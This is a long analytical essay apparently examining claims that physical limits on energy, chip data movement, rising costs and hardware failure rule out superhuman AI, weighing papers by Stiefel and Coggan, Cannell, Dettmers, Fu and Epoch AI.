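Step 4 contains an arithmetic error. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives about 2.2 × 10^8, roughly a quarter of the figure in the paper. With the correct number, beating one brain would take about 2.4 × 10^14 watts instead of 9.7 × 10^14. That is still 200 times the generating capacity of the United States, so correcting the error doesn't settle whether the argument works.

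A more serious problem is that the simulation measures the energy needed to imitate a brain's cells in detail, but the argument depends on the energy needed to do what the brain does. Suppose a person imitates an AI chip with pencil and paper, taking a minute over each arithmetic step. A 12-watt brain uses 720 joules in that minute, while the chip uses about 10^−13 joules for the same step. By this measure the chip is 7 × 10^15 times as efficient as the brain, a bigger advantage than the one Stiefel and Coggan give the brain. Yet it would be wrong to conclude from this that people can't match a chip at anything useful.

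Stiefel and Coggan say that their figure is a lower bound, because the simulation leaves out much of what happens inside neurons, such as networks of interacting molecules. Adding those details would increase the computation the simulation needs and raise f, but it would not make the brain's tasks any harder. This is another sign that f measures the wrong thing.

They anticipate part of this objection, agreeing that a machine need not copy a brain's exact structure to match its performance. They consider a simpler imitation that uses a thousandth of the energy, and write that this would reduce the energy problem without solving it. Dividing 9.7 × 10^14 watts by 1,000 gives 970 gigawatts, slightly less than the generating capacity of the United States. It would be absurd to use that much power for one mind, but the result contradicts their statement that any reasonable assumptions put the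 requirement orders of magnitude above what a large industrial country uses.

### The equation with a smaller efficiency factor

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a far lower estimate of the brain's advantage. It estimates that, on the same kind of pattern-recognition task, the brain does about 30 to 3,000 times as much computing per joule as current AI hardware (1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude). The estimate is rough because it depends on how many operations we assume the brain performs, and the paper calls comparisons between different kinds of hardware qualitative. But it is closer to the quantity in the equation than the energy needed to simulate cells is.

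| Efficiency factor f | Power to beat one brain threefold | Power to beat 8 billion brains threefold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 × 10^13 (Stiefel and Coggan) | 9.7 × 10^14 W | 7.8 × 10^24 W |
| 2.7 × 10^10 (with their 1,000-fold saving) | 9.7 × 10^11 W | 7.8 × 10^21 W |
| 3,000 | 108 kW | 8.6 × 10^14 W |
| 1,000 | 36 kW | 2.9 × 10^14 W |
| 30 | 1.1 kW | 8.6 × 10^12 W |

If the factor f is 1,000, beating one brain threefold takes 36 kilowatts, less than a single rack of modern AI chips can draw. Beating all of humanity threefold still takes about 3 × 10^14 watts, around 14 times humanity's current energy use. The argument therefore depends on assuming that equal intelligence requires equal computation, which justifies an enormous f, and that the machine has to beat everyone at once.

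### Whether equal intelligence takes equal computation

*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports the energy used by GPUs running language models that anyone can download. One test was the AIME, a three-hour, 15-problem exam for strong American high-school mathematicians. Models that scored above 80% used between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours per correct answer, depending on the model and the hardware. A 20-watt brain uses 60 watt-hours in three hours, so a student who solved 12 of the 15 problems would use 5 watt-hours per correct answer. The models therefore used between 0.3 and 10 times as much energy per correct answer as the student's brain would.

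*Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) found similar amounts of energy use on a recent Nvidia chip, the B200. When models reasoned through a problem, a response used 4,625 joules on average, which a 20-watt brain uses in just under four minutes. A response in ordinary conversation used about a twenty-fifth as much.

These comparisons leave out some of the energy used. Takahashi and Hayashi stress that comparing the efficiency of brains and machines means little unless people state exactly what they count. The AIME figures cover the GPUs but not the cooling, the student's figure covers the brain but not the rest of the body, and neither includes the energy used for learning. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) puts the electricity for training a leading language model at around 50 gigawatt-hours, as much as 14,000 human brains use in their first 20 years. Developers train the model only once, though, and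 can then run a great many copies of it.

Even with generous allowance for these gaps, the measurements are far from the equation's prediction. A 12-watt brain uses 2.4 watt-hours in the 12 minutes that the exam allows per problem. If a computer had to do as much computation as the brain at Stiefel and Coggan's efficiency figure, it would use 65 terawatt-hours per problem, roughly Switzerland's annual electricity use.

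The equation predicts far too much energy even if, as a defender could argue, solving the problem takes only a small part of the brain's computation. Much of what a student's brain does in an exam must indeed have nothing to do with mathematics, since Toyoizumi and colleagues point out that the brain's energy use stays remarkably stable whatever it is doing. But if only a millionth of the brain's computation went into the problem, the equation would still predict 65 megawatt-hours per answer, over a million times what the least efficient model used.

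AI systems that perform equally well also differ greatly in how much energy they use. The main comparison in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* covered 82 combinations of model and settings, of which only 21 offered the best available trade-off between score and energy. The others typically used about three to five times as much energy as an alternative that scored at least as well, and in one case 27 times as much.

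Stiefel and Coggan answer all such evidence by saying that success in limited domains doesn't count. They exclude finding a way through a maze and writing text. A machine will match human intelligence, they say, only when it replicates the highest human abilities, including acting on its own and adapting. They grant that AI is arguably superhuman at chess, but contrast chess with handling the real world. In 2023 they wrote that even building a footpath takes more computation than any AI system could manage.

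The reply makes a fair point about breadth. Nobody has measured the energy a machine would need to match the best people at nearly all cognitive work, and a mathematics exam can't tell us how much that is. But the "limited domains" are now broad. They include the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude, which is hard to describe as recombining training data.

The reply also makes the assumption impossible to test. Stiefel and Coggan state as a "presumption" that no machine will achieve intelligence, however one defines it, without computation as complex as the brain's, and they rule out "shortcuts" through clever programming. If a machine did all human work with a thousandth of the brain's computation, they could keep their claim by saying that the machine wasn't intelligent, but its performance would still be superhuman.

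They also concede that other technologies might succeed where present chips fail. They are hopeful about computers that follow biological principles, perhaps built from large organic molecules, and about organoids, small clumps of living neurons grown in a dish. They are less hopeful about quantum and optical computing, which they say don't yet work reliably at a relevant scale. So even if every number in the equation were right, it would limit silicon chips and not AI in general.

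### Whether the machine has to beat everyone

Stiefel and Coggan compare the machine with all 8 billion people because humans achieve far more in groups than alone. That is true, and the comparison is right for the collective grade of superhuman capability but wrong for the other grades. A machine, like a person, can be the best mathematician in the world without outthinking everyone else put together.

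Multiplying by 8 billion also overstates what the collective grade requires. Stiefel and Coggan acknowledge that ten people working together don't produce ten times the output of one, but still use the full number. At any moment, many of those people are asleep, and many others are working on problems that someone else has already solved. But the machine may waste effort in the same ways, so a defender can reasonably keep a large G.

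Energy rules out the collective grade only while chips remain much less efficient than brains. With an efficiency factor of 1,000, no country could power a machine that outdid humanity threefold. If chips became as efficient as brains, the machine would need only 288 gigawatts by the same equation, about a quarter of the generating capacity of the United States.

Coggan has since applied the argument to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within a few years. In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) restate the equation and write that energy limits alone very likely make the progress imagined for a superintelligence called Agent-4 physically impossible with current chips.

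The claim "very likely physically impossible" comes without a calculation, but the scenario gives enough detail to try one. It has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 thinking at 50 times human speed, equivalent to 15 million people thinking at normal speed. At 12 watts each, those people's brains would use 180 megawatts. If machines need 30 times as much energy as brains to do the same thinking, they would use 5.4 gigawatts, which is a lot for one company but not physically impossible. If they need 1,000 times as much, they would use 180 gigawatts, and the objection would be a good one. The claim is therefore too strong, because it assumes that we know this ratio much better than we do.

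Most of the paper by Chiel and colleagues is about closing the gap. They suggest copying features of the brain such as sparse activity, in which most neurons are inactive at any moment. They add that many of these ideas would help little on today's GPUs, so engineers may have to design new hardware around them.

### Cannell's case that brains are already near the limit

If brains are close to the best that physics allows, engineers can do no more than close the gap. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI hardware, argued this in 2022. A switch that used only the minimum energy set by the Landauer limit would constantly flip by accident, so Cannell says a reliable one needs about 50 times as much. Sending a signal along a wire also uses energy for every nanometre it travels. An efficient computer should therefore store information where it uses it, as the brain does.

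A synapse, the junction between two neurons, stores the strength of a connection, multiplies incoming signals by it and adjusts it, in one tiny place. A GPU has to fetch the corresponding numbers from separate memory. In *USD250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's brain efficiency*, a discussion page from 2023, Cannell estimates that fetching one 8-bit number takes about 10^−11 joules. Doing that 10^14 times a second, about as often as Cannell thinks the brain's synapses operate, takes a kilowatt, or roughly 100 times the power of the brain. Although Cannell strongly believes that the brain is efficient, this gap is far smaller than Stiefel and Coggan's factor of 27 trillion.

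Cannell was arguing against a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI slightly smarter than humans rewrites its own code and quickly becomes vastly more capable on the same hardware. If brains are nearly optimal, there is much less room for that kind of improvement.

Several physicists and engineers think Cannell overstates how close brains are to the minimum energy use that physics allows. One commenter on the discussion page pointed out that a single signal across a synapse involves about 10,000 molecules, which the cell then has to use energy to pump back. Such a process seems unlikely to be near the minimum. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020) records similar doubts from the physicist Jess Riedel, who mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

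*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* gives the most careful rebuttal. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing information but none for moving it. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. A machine can also recover part of the energy it uses to represent a bit, so it can be reliable without using up 50 times the minimum. Cannell's energy figure for multiplying two 8-bit numbers assumes a noisy analogue signal like the brain's, and is about 19,000 times the thermodynamic minimum for doing it digitally.

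Cannell replied that the limits were those of conventional computers, which lose the energy of each bit they erase, and that nobody yet knows how to build a practical alternative. This makes the claim much more defensible, but it now rests on a judgement about engineering rather than a law of nature. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports that the organiser of a prize contest on the dispute was sympathetic to Cannell at first but became much more skeptical, partly because Cannell's model of energy loss in wires seemed likely to be invalid. One prize-winning entry gave a worked example of an ordinary type of coaxial cable that would break Cannell's supposed limit.

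A comment on the same page raises a problem for any comparison of brains with chips. FLOP/s measures what a machine delivers, since a million FLOP/s means a million correct sums or products every second. Nobody can say what a million synaptic operations a second deliver. The comment cites Joe Carlsmith's report on how much computing power it takes to match the brain. Carlsmith warns there that such estimates can suggest how much is enough but not the minimum required, which is what a bridging premise needs.

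### Buying more power

Even if Cannell is right that no conventional computer will ever do much better per watt than a brain, a computer could still outperform a brain by using more power. Evolution had to make brains energy-efficient because food was scarce, but a company can buy more electricity. One commenter on *USD250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's brain efficiency* observed that if a machine needed 1,000 times the brain's power to match a human, its electricity would still cost less than the minimum wage. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that much power, 20 kilowatts, costs $3 an hour, compared with the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

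More power doesn't automatically produce better thinking, because running more copies of an AI increases the amount of work done more reliably than its quality. Critics of Cannell who point to cheap electricity therefore also need a method for turning extra computation into higher quality. Scaling laws suggest that such methods exist but have sharply diminishing returns.

Cannell largely agrees with the point about electricity and doesn't deny that AI can surpass humans, but still worries about how many AIs the power supply could support. If each human-level AI needed 20 kilowatts, the five terawatts that Cannell takes as an upper limit on world power production would support only 250 million of them. That is a real limit, but it is nearly 30 times the number of full-time researchers in the world, and the machines wouldn't need to sleep. Both sides of the exchange also expected chips to run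 short long before electricity did.

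## Arguments from chips, data movement and rising cost

The claim about pregnancy is a side argument in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. Most of the post is about the chips that AI runs on, a subject Dettmers knows well from years of research on making models run with cheaper, less precise arithmetic. The main argument has five premises:

1. Moving data costs more than computing on it, and the gap widens as transistors shrink.
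2. Linear progress needs exponential resources.
3. GPUs stopped improving in performance per cost around 2018, and later gains came from one-off features.
4. AI therefore has one or two years of scaling left, counting from December 2025.
5. A superintelligence could not change this, because chips, networks and neural-network designs are already close to the best that physics allows.

Dettmers concludes that AGI will not happen and that superintelligence is a fantasy. But none of the five premises covers how much compute superhuman capability requires, so the argument has no explicit link between its premises and its conclusion. Dettmers counts physical work as part of AGI and expects robots to fall short at it because data about the physical world is expensive to collect and many chores aren't worth automating. Neither reason applies to proving theorems or writing software.

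### Why chips wait for data

A GPU does its arithmetic in many small units, each with a little fast memory beside it. The whole chip shares a larger memory further away, and the largest sits in stacks next to the chip. On Nvidia's H100, fetching a number takes roughly 30 clock cycles from the nearest memory, over 200 from the shared one and around 500 or more from the stacks. Dettmers points out that the small and large memories on a processor use the same technology. The large ones are slower because a bigger memory is, on average, further from the arithmetic.

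Dettmers also writes that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. That is true of the delay in a bare wire, but chip designers put amplifiers along long wires, so the delay grows roughly in proportion to length, less steeply than the post suggests.

How much data movement matters depends on how often a chip can reuse the data it fetches. Nvidia's B200 can do about 2,250 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, while its memory delivers about 8 trillion bytes a second. To run at full speed, the chip has to do about 280 operations for every byte it fetches. Multiplying two square matrices (grids of numbers) d wide takes about 2d³ operations and moves about 3d² numbers in and out of memory. At two bytes per number, that is d/3 operations per byte. Matrices 10,000 wide allow more than 3,000 operations per byte, which is enough for full speed, but with matrices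 100 wide the figure falls to 33 and the chip can reach at most 12% of its speed.

Generating text for a single user uses the chip even less efficiently. To produce each token, the chip fetches every parameter it needs and uses it for one multiplication and one addition, or about one operation per byte, which leaves over 99% of its arithmetic capacity idle. Companies avoid this by serving many users at once, so that each fetched parameter is used in more calculations. Dettmers therefore says that large models are cheap to run only for companies with many users.

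So the first premise is broadly right, and the gap has widened. Between Nvidia's V100 of 2017 and the B200, 16-bit arithmetic per chip grew 18-fold, while memory bandwidth grew only about ninefold. In 2026 lecture slides at Stanford, the computer architect John Hennessy expects the gap to keep growing and notes that stacked memory delivers more data per second but does not shorten the wait for the first byte. Slow memory raises the cost of each useful operation and favors designs that reuse data, but it does not set a ceiling on what a computer can do.

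### How far a training run can spread

Clusters have the same problem on a larger scale, because chips that share a job have to wait for one another's results. Engineers can give each chip different training examples, but the chips must then combine their corrections before updating the parameters. Engineers can also give each chip different layers of the network, so that each chip passes its results to the next. Or they can split the matrices within a layer across chips, which must then exchange results after every one or two multiplications. Large training runs combine these methods. For the language model Falcon-180B, engineers split the examples 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the matrices 8 ways, using 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips.

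Every further split of the work leaves each chip with smaller matrices and more messages to send. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* (November 2024) calculated that, for a three-month run with the technology of the time, this stops being worthwhile at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Beyond that size, chips spend more time moving data than computing, and adding chips helps less and less.

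A second threshold, at about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, is a "latency wall" that no number of chips can get past. Training consists of steps that have to happen in order, because each one starts from the parameters that the previous one produced. Larger models need more steps, so each step must be shorter if the run is to finish on time. With N parameters, 20N tokens of text and B tokens per step, a run takes 20N/B steps. Each step passes forwards and backwards through every layer, with about four rounds of messages per layer. The run can finish in time t only if

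N ≤ t × B / (80 × layers × delay per message)

Epoch AI assumes a three-month training run, 4 million tokens per step, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds. Under these assumptions, the largest possible model has about 360 trillion parameters, which the article rounds to 400 trillion. Training it takes 1.8 billion steps of 4.3 milliseconds each, and the messages alone take up all of that time.

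This is the best-supported limit in the debate about chips, but it is not a law of nature. In 9 microseconds, light travels 1.8 kilometres through optical fibre, much further than most messages in a data centre travel. Most of the delay therefore comes from switches and software, which engineers can improve. However, Epoch AI notes that delay has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware.

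The three-month training time is also a choice. Laboratories rarely train for longer than six months because their hardware and methods would go out of date. In the formula, the largest possible model grows in proportion to the training time, and the compute needed to train it grows with the square of its size. A year-long run could therefore use 16 times as much compute as a three-month run before reaching the wall.

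Epoch AI considers larger steps the most promising way forward. Processing more tokens before each update reduces the number of updates needed, but beyond some point the extra tokens add little. Researchers disagree about where that point is. A study that appeared just before Epoch AI's paper found that the useful step size grows faster than Epoch AI had assumed, which would raise the efficiency threshold from 2 × 10^28 to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

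The largest known training run in late 2024 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and training compute had been growing four- or fivefold a year. Epoch AI expected runs to reach the lower threshold of 2 × 10^28 FLOP in around three years, though at that growth rate it would take closer to four. If the trend has continued, the largest runs of late 2026 use about 10^27 FLOP, a twentieth of the threshold. So data movement may well become a serious obstacle around 2028, but it can't explain a plateau before then. Nobody has shown that superhuman performance across nearly all cognitive work needs a training run larger than the threshold.

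### Whether GPUs peaked in 2018

The third premise is the easiest to check. Dettmers lists the one-off features that raised performance after 2018: 16-bit arithmetic, circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, stacked memory, faster copying of data, then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. Halving the number of bits lets a chip do about twice as many operations, but designers can halve four bits only twice more. Dettmers's own research suggests that going below four already means trading one kind of efficiency for another.

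Epoch AI tracked the performance per dollar that buyers of AI chips got from 2023 to the end of 2025, using a measure that removes this effect. It multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. Performance per dollar still rose by about 49% a year. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, offers about 3.6 times as much performance per dollar as the A100 of 2020, and both chips came out after the supposed peak.

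Performance per dollar hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, took over the market. Someone looking at the data in early 2024 could easily have thought that progress had stopped.

Arithmetic per watt has improved as well. The V100 did 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 300 watts, while the B200 does 2,250 trillion on about 1,000 watts, or 5.4 times as many per watt. The V100 already had 16-bit arithmetic, dedicated matrix circuits and stacked memory, so those features can't account for the gain.

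A defender of Dettmers can reply, with good reason, that all these figures describe peak arithmetic, which is the easy part according to the first premise. Epoch AI found that the H100 has a lower maximum efficient training scale than the older A100, because its memory and network connections did not keep pace with its arithmetic. Prices also reflect profit margins, and Google's chips look especially cheap in the data partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners rather than a chip seller such as Nvidia.

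Other measures could make progress look slower. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts 32-bit arithmetic, and according to its notes, real training may run faster because it uses fewer bits. Still, no reasonable reading of the evidence supports a peak in 2018. At most, Dettmers has shown that useful performance has grown more slowly than the figures on specification sheets.

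Epoch AI's figures on Google's TPU shipments imply that the average chip shipped in the third quarter of 2026 was about a fifth more powerful than in the second. This is weak evidence because it covers one quarter and one company, but it suggests that hardware is still improving.

### Fu's reply about unused capacity

Dan Fu, a researcher at the University of California, San Diego, answered Dettmers within days in a post called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu is also vice president of kernels at Together AI. (Kernels are the low-level programs that tell a chip how to do a calculation.) The company sells computing for AI, so it has a commercial interest in the view that more computing will produce better AI.

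Together AI's summary of the post, *Research POV* (2025), gives two main reasons to expect further progress. First, leading training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips can do, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. Better software and 4-bit training could use much of the rest. Second, models lag behind hardware, since the models people were using in December 2025 were trained on older chips.

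The 20% figure can support either side. Under the first premise, chips would spend most of their time waiting for data, so low use is partly a symptom of the problem Dettmers describes. It shows room for improvement only if better software can shorten the wait. Software probably can to some extent, since Meta reported using 38 to 43% of its chips' capacity when it trained Llama 3.1 in 2024. Doubling the useful work from the same chips therefore looks realistic.

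But even perfect use would give only a fivefold gain. If 4-bit training doubled the speed again, the total gain would be tenfold, which matches the "next order of magnitude" in Together AI's summary. When compute grows four- or fivefold a year, a tenfold gain equals about a year and a half of growth. Fu's first point is a good answer to the claim that only one or two years of scaling remain, but it only postpones the end of scaling.

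The second point has held up well. Blackwell chips' share of the spending in Epoch AI's data rose from 20% in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later. Most of this hardware was therefore too new to have trained the models Dettmers was judging.

Fu and Dettmers debated the question in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). They disagreed about hardware but agreed that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had become very useful. Dettmers said that agents should write over 90% of code and text. In a blog post that month, *Use Agents or Be Left Behind?* (2026), Dettmers was more cautious about other work. He described building an agent system for email that turned out to be slower than using Gmail.

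This is consistent with the December post, since an AI that writes nearly all code and text could still be unable to fold laundry. But on Dettmers's definition, AI could outperform the best humans at nearly all cognitive work without being AGI, so the claim that "AGI will not happen" rules out little.

### The forecasts from 2020 and 2025

Dettmers had predicted an early end to progress before. In about August 2020, in a comment on the LessWrong discussion *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* (2020), he listed several physical limits on computers: structures can't be smaller than atoms, a surface can shed only so much heat, and signals can't travel faster than light. He forecast that computers would reach all these limits "within a couple of years" and that models would not improve much after that. He considered two more orders of magnitude realistic and anything beyond that "wishful thinking",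 though he thought networks designed to spread better across chips might add one or two more.

Those two years ended in 2022. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most prominent language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The largest known run of late 2024 used about 160 times as much, an increase of more than two orders of magnitude in about four years. On the same trend, the increase would have passed three orders of magnitude by now. The commenter didn't define the orders of magnitude precisely but plainly expected models to stop improving much, whereas they kept improving substantially.

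One reply in *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* argued that the forecast might fail because the limits on moving data came from particular technologies, not from physical law. It suggested ways around them, such as stacking memory and joining several small chips in one package. Nvidia's B200 does both, with two chips and eight stacks of memory in a single package. In the 2025 post, Dettmers names advanced packaging among the few hardware improvements still to come.

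The 2020 forecast did set a high bar for AGI, requiring it to match a competent human without making "silly" mistakes. If occasional mistakes were acceptable, Dettmers largely agreed with another forecaster in the thread, who gave a 25% chance that existing techniques would lead to AGI between 2024 and 2037. So the AGI forecast was more moderate than it sounds, and the forecast about hardware and models is the one that clearly failed.

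The December 2025 post again allowed one or two years. The first year is almost over, but the second runs until December 2027, so it is too early for a final verdict. Dettmers had also suggested that Google's latest Gemini model might signal a plateau, but 2026 doesn't look like one, given the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the other results in mathematics and software described at the start. These advances count against the prediction that AI would stop improving in any meaningful way, though they don't prove that scaling alone still works, because they came from a mixture of more compute, better training methods and more computing at the time of use.

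### What exponential cost rules out

Dettmers gives two reasons for the second premise, that linear progress needs exponential resources. Resources take up space, so it gets harder to bring more of them together. Ideas within a field also overlap, so each new one tends to refine an old one and adds less. The post's main example is particle physics, where experiments cost billions of dollars and have recently ruled out theories without producing a better one. For AI, scaling laws are stronger evidence than any such analogy, and they support the premise fairly well for a fixed training method.

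But the history that Dettmers builds on this premise is wrong. He writes that GPUs used to improve fast enough to offset the exponential cost of progress, so roughly linear spending bought linear gains, and that costs have only now become exponential. But from 2010 to 2024, training compute grew four- or fivefold a year, far faster than chips improved. If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, spending has to roughly triple each year to make up the difference. AI companies have therefore paid exponentially rising costs for more than a decade, and progress continued because they could afford them.

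Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres and other capital goods in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Their plans for 2026, which Fortune reported in October, add up to as much as $740 billion, an increase of up to 80%. If the total kept growing at that rate, it would exceed the entire output of the US economy, about $31 trillion, in 2033, so growth has to slow well before then, whatever happens to chips.

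A laboratory would need about 5.7 million B200 chips, running at 20% of their capacity, to reach the 2 × 10^28 FLOP threshold in 90 days. At perhaps $40,000 each, the chips would cost about $230 billion, slightly more than Amazon, the largest spender of the four, plans to invest in 2026. They would draw 5.7 gigawatts, not counting cooling. Better chips and software would reduce these figures, but for the next few years money and power look like tighter limits than data movement.

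Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* supports the same conclusion. It estimated that the available text, images and video would support training runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP by 2030. According to The Decoder's summary, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute behind GPT-4, should be technically feasible by then, with power supply and chip production as the main obstacles. A run of that size would be ten times the threshold for efficient training, so it would need larger training steps or waste a lot of chips.

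Dettmers writes that further scaling will soon be "physically infeasible", but bases this on exponential cost, which is an economic limit. A physical limit holds however much anyone is willing to pay, whereas an economic limit shifts with prices and with what the product earns. If AI does work worth trillions of dollars, companies can justify larger data centres, but if investors lose confidence, spending can fall long before any technical obstacle appears.

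Economic limits make progress slower. Suppose, as a simple model, that AI takes one equal step forward each time its training compute grows tenfold. The time per step then depends on how fast compute grows:

| What happens to spending and chips | Yearly growth in compute | Years per step |
|---|---|---|
| Both continue as in recent years | 4.5-fold | 1.5 |
| Spending stays flat, chips improve as in 2023–2025 | 1.49-fold | 5.8 |
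| Spending stays flat, chips improve much more slowly | 1.2-fold | 12.6 |

If spending levelled off tomorrow, each tenfold increase in compute would take about six years instead of a year and a half. This is a serious argument for "not soon" if superhuman AI is several such increases away and only more compute can bring it closer. But better algorithms can too. Epoch AI estimates that they cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year, which is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute every 1.3 years. That rate would probably fall too if laboratories had less compute for experiments.

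The table doesn't support "never". On a logarithmic curve, progress slows but continues without an upper limit until some physical limit ends the growth in compute. To get from exponentially growing compute requirements to "never", Dettmers would have to show that the remaining steps require more compute than physics allows.

The post also contains evidence that many expensive steps aren't needed. Dettmers writes that small Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI have reached frontier performance without many resources, and argues from this that giant data centres may be a bad investment. He may be right, but if so, frontier performance doesn't require exponential resources. One could reply that catching up costs less than leading because followers can copy methods that others paid to discover. Even so, the cost of reaching a given level falls once someone has reached it.

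### What AI has improved so far

The fifth premise is that even a superintelligence would find little left to improve. Dettmers expects it to fill gaps in what AI can do without pushing the frontier forward. AI systems have now done enough computing research to partly test this claim. The best-known example is in matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network.

The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) explains that researchers can extend a fast method for small matrices to large ones by dividing the large ones into pieces. Applied this way, Strassen's method lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Later work had reduced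 it to 2.371 by 2024, but the latest improvements changed only the third or fourth decimal place.

That looked like an example of Dettmers's second premise, a mature field in which each idea refines the last and adds less. Then in October 2026 an AI model at OpenAI found methods that lower the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25. On 24 November OpenAI published a proof, also by AI, that no method can do better. So returns in a field can diminish because of the approach people have been taking, even when a much better one is still undiscovered.

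Neither result has made chips or AI models faster, as NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* points out for the November proof. An exponent describes how the number of operations grows as matrices grow without limit, and it leaves out the constant factor. If a method takes c × n^2.25 operations for matrices of width n, it needs fewer operations than the textbook method only when n is larger than c^(4/3). If c is 1,000, the width must exceed 10,000, which is a normal size in AI, but if c is a million, it must exceed 100 million, far beyond any matrix in use.

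Fast methods also replace multiplications with extra additions on intermediate results, which the chip has to store and fetch. They save arithmetic, which takes little time and energy, but require moving more data, so the first premise helps explain why even Strassen's method is rare on GPUs.

The November proof also shows that any exact general method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, according to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. For matrices 10,000 wide, that is about 500 million, compared with a trillion for the textbook method, so no such method can reduce the count by more than a factor of 2,000. This limit applies only to exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices. Neural networks tolerate approximate answers, and a different network design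 might need fewer multiplications.

AI's practical contributions so far are more modest. Kasanmascheff mentions in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way in 2025 to multiply four-by-four complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method. Google DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve had made an important kernel for its Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened their training by 1%. These look like the gap-filling improvements that Dettmers expects. Together AI says that current models can write fast GPU kernels with human guidance, which could help reduce the unused capacity that Fu describes.

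Whether many such gains could add up to self-sustaining progress depends on more than how hard research becomes. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the balance with a ratio:

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much a small improvement in AI raises the productivity of later AI research, χ is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, human review and other bottlenecks, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Improvements amplify one another from one generation of AI to the next when R is above 1, and their effect fades when R is below 1.

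Suppose one unit of progress makes AI research 30% more productive, half of this gain survives, and the next unit is 20% harder. R is then 0.15/0.20, or 0.75, and there is no runaway. If 80% of the gain survives, R rises to 1.2, which is enough for a runaway. Dettmers's claim that progress keeps getting harder means that σ is above zero. But ruling out a runaway requires σ to be larger than χ × a, and the post doesn't estimate either quantity.

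The model also gives doubters some support, because if a research approach has a finite limit, σ grows without bound as AI gets close to it, and R must eventually drop below 1. Burtsev notes that a new approach could move that limit. The model doesn't establish whether the limit lies above or below human ability. Burtsev set its thresholds for AGI and superintelligence below the limit, but only as illustrative values.

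Even if R never rises above 1, people can keep improving AI with more chips, better training and more research. The systems that beat the best humans at chess and Go came from human engineering, not an intelligence explosion. The fifth premise is therefore mainly an argument against such an explosion. Even if the premise is correct, AI could still surpass humans at nearly all cognitive work.

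## Whether large machines break down too often

The argument from breakdown rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose each part of a machine, such as a chip or a cable, fails at random, once in an average time m, and a job needs all n parts at once. The mean time between failures for the whole machine is then

M = m / n

and the chance that it runs for a time t without any failure is

P = e^(−t/M)

Meta's training of its Llama 3 model provides real numbers for these formulas. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a cluster of 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, which is one every 3.1 hours, or one per GPU every 5.8 years. GPU problems caused 59% of the interruptions, and failures of cables, software and other things caused the rest. At the overall rate, the chance that the cluster would run for 54 days without an interruption was about 1 in 10^182, and a cluster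 of 100,000 GPUs would have an interruption every half hour.

If a job of length T has to start again from the beginning after every failure, it takes M × (e^(T/M) − 1) on average to finish, where M is the average time between failures. With a failure every 3.1 hours on average, one day's work would take about 300 days, and two days' work about 1,900 years. A large enough machine would therefore practically never finish, and nobody will be able to build superhuman AI if it needs such a machine.

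This hardware version of the argument is a reconstruction. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000), the best-known writer to argue from the fragility of computers, blamed software. But the hardware version deserves a test because its arithmetic is correct. It assumes that a failure destroys all the work done so far and that the job needs every part.

### How often to save

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a job's state from which it can restart after a breakdown. In training, that state consists mainly of the network's parameters and some running averages that guide the next adjustment. Saving too often wastes time, but saving too rarely means repeating a lot of work after a failure. If each save takes a time c and the job saves at intervals of t, the share of time lost is

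L = c/t + t/(2M)

The second term has a 2 in it because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves. The loss is smallest when

t = √(2cM), which gives L = √(2c/M)

Engineers call this the Young–Daly rule. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* derives it from scratch and credits a 1974 paper by Young. (Daly refined it later.)

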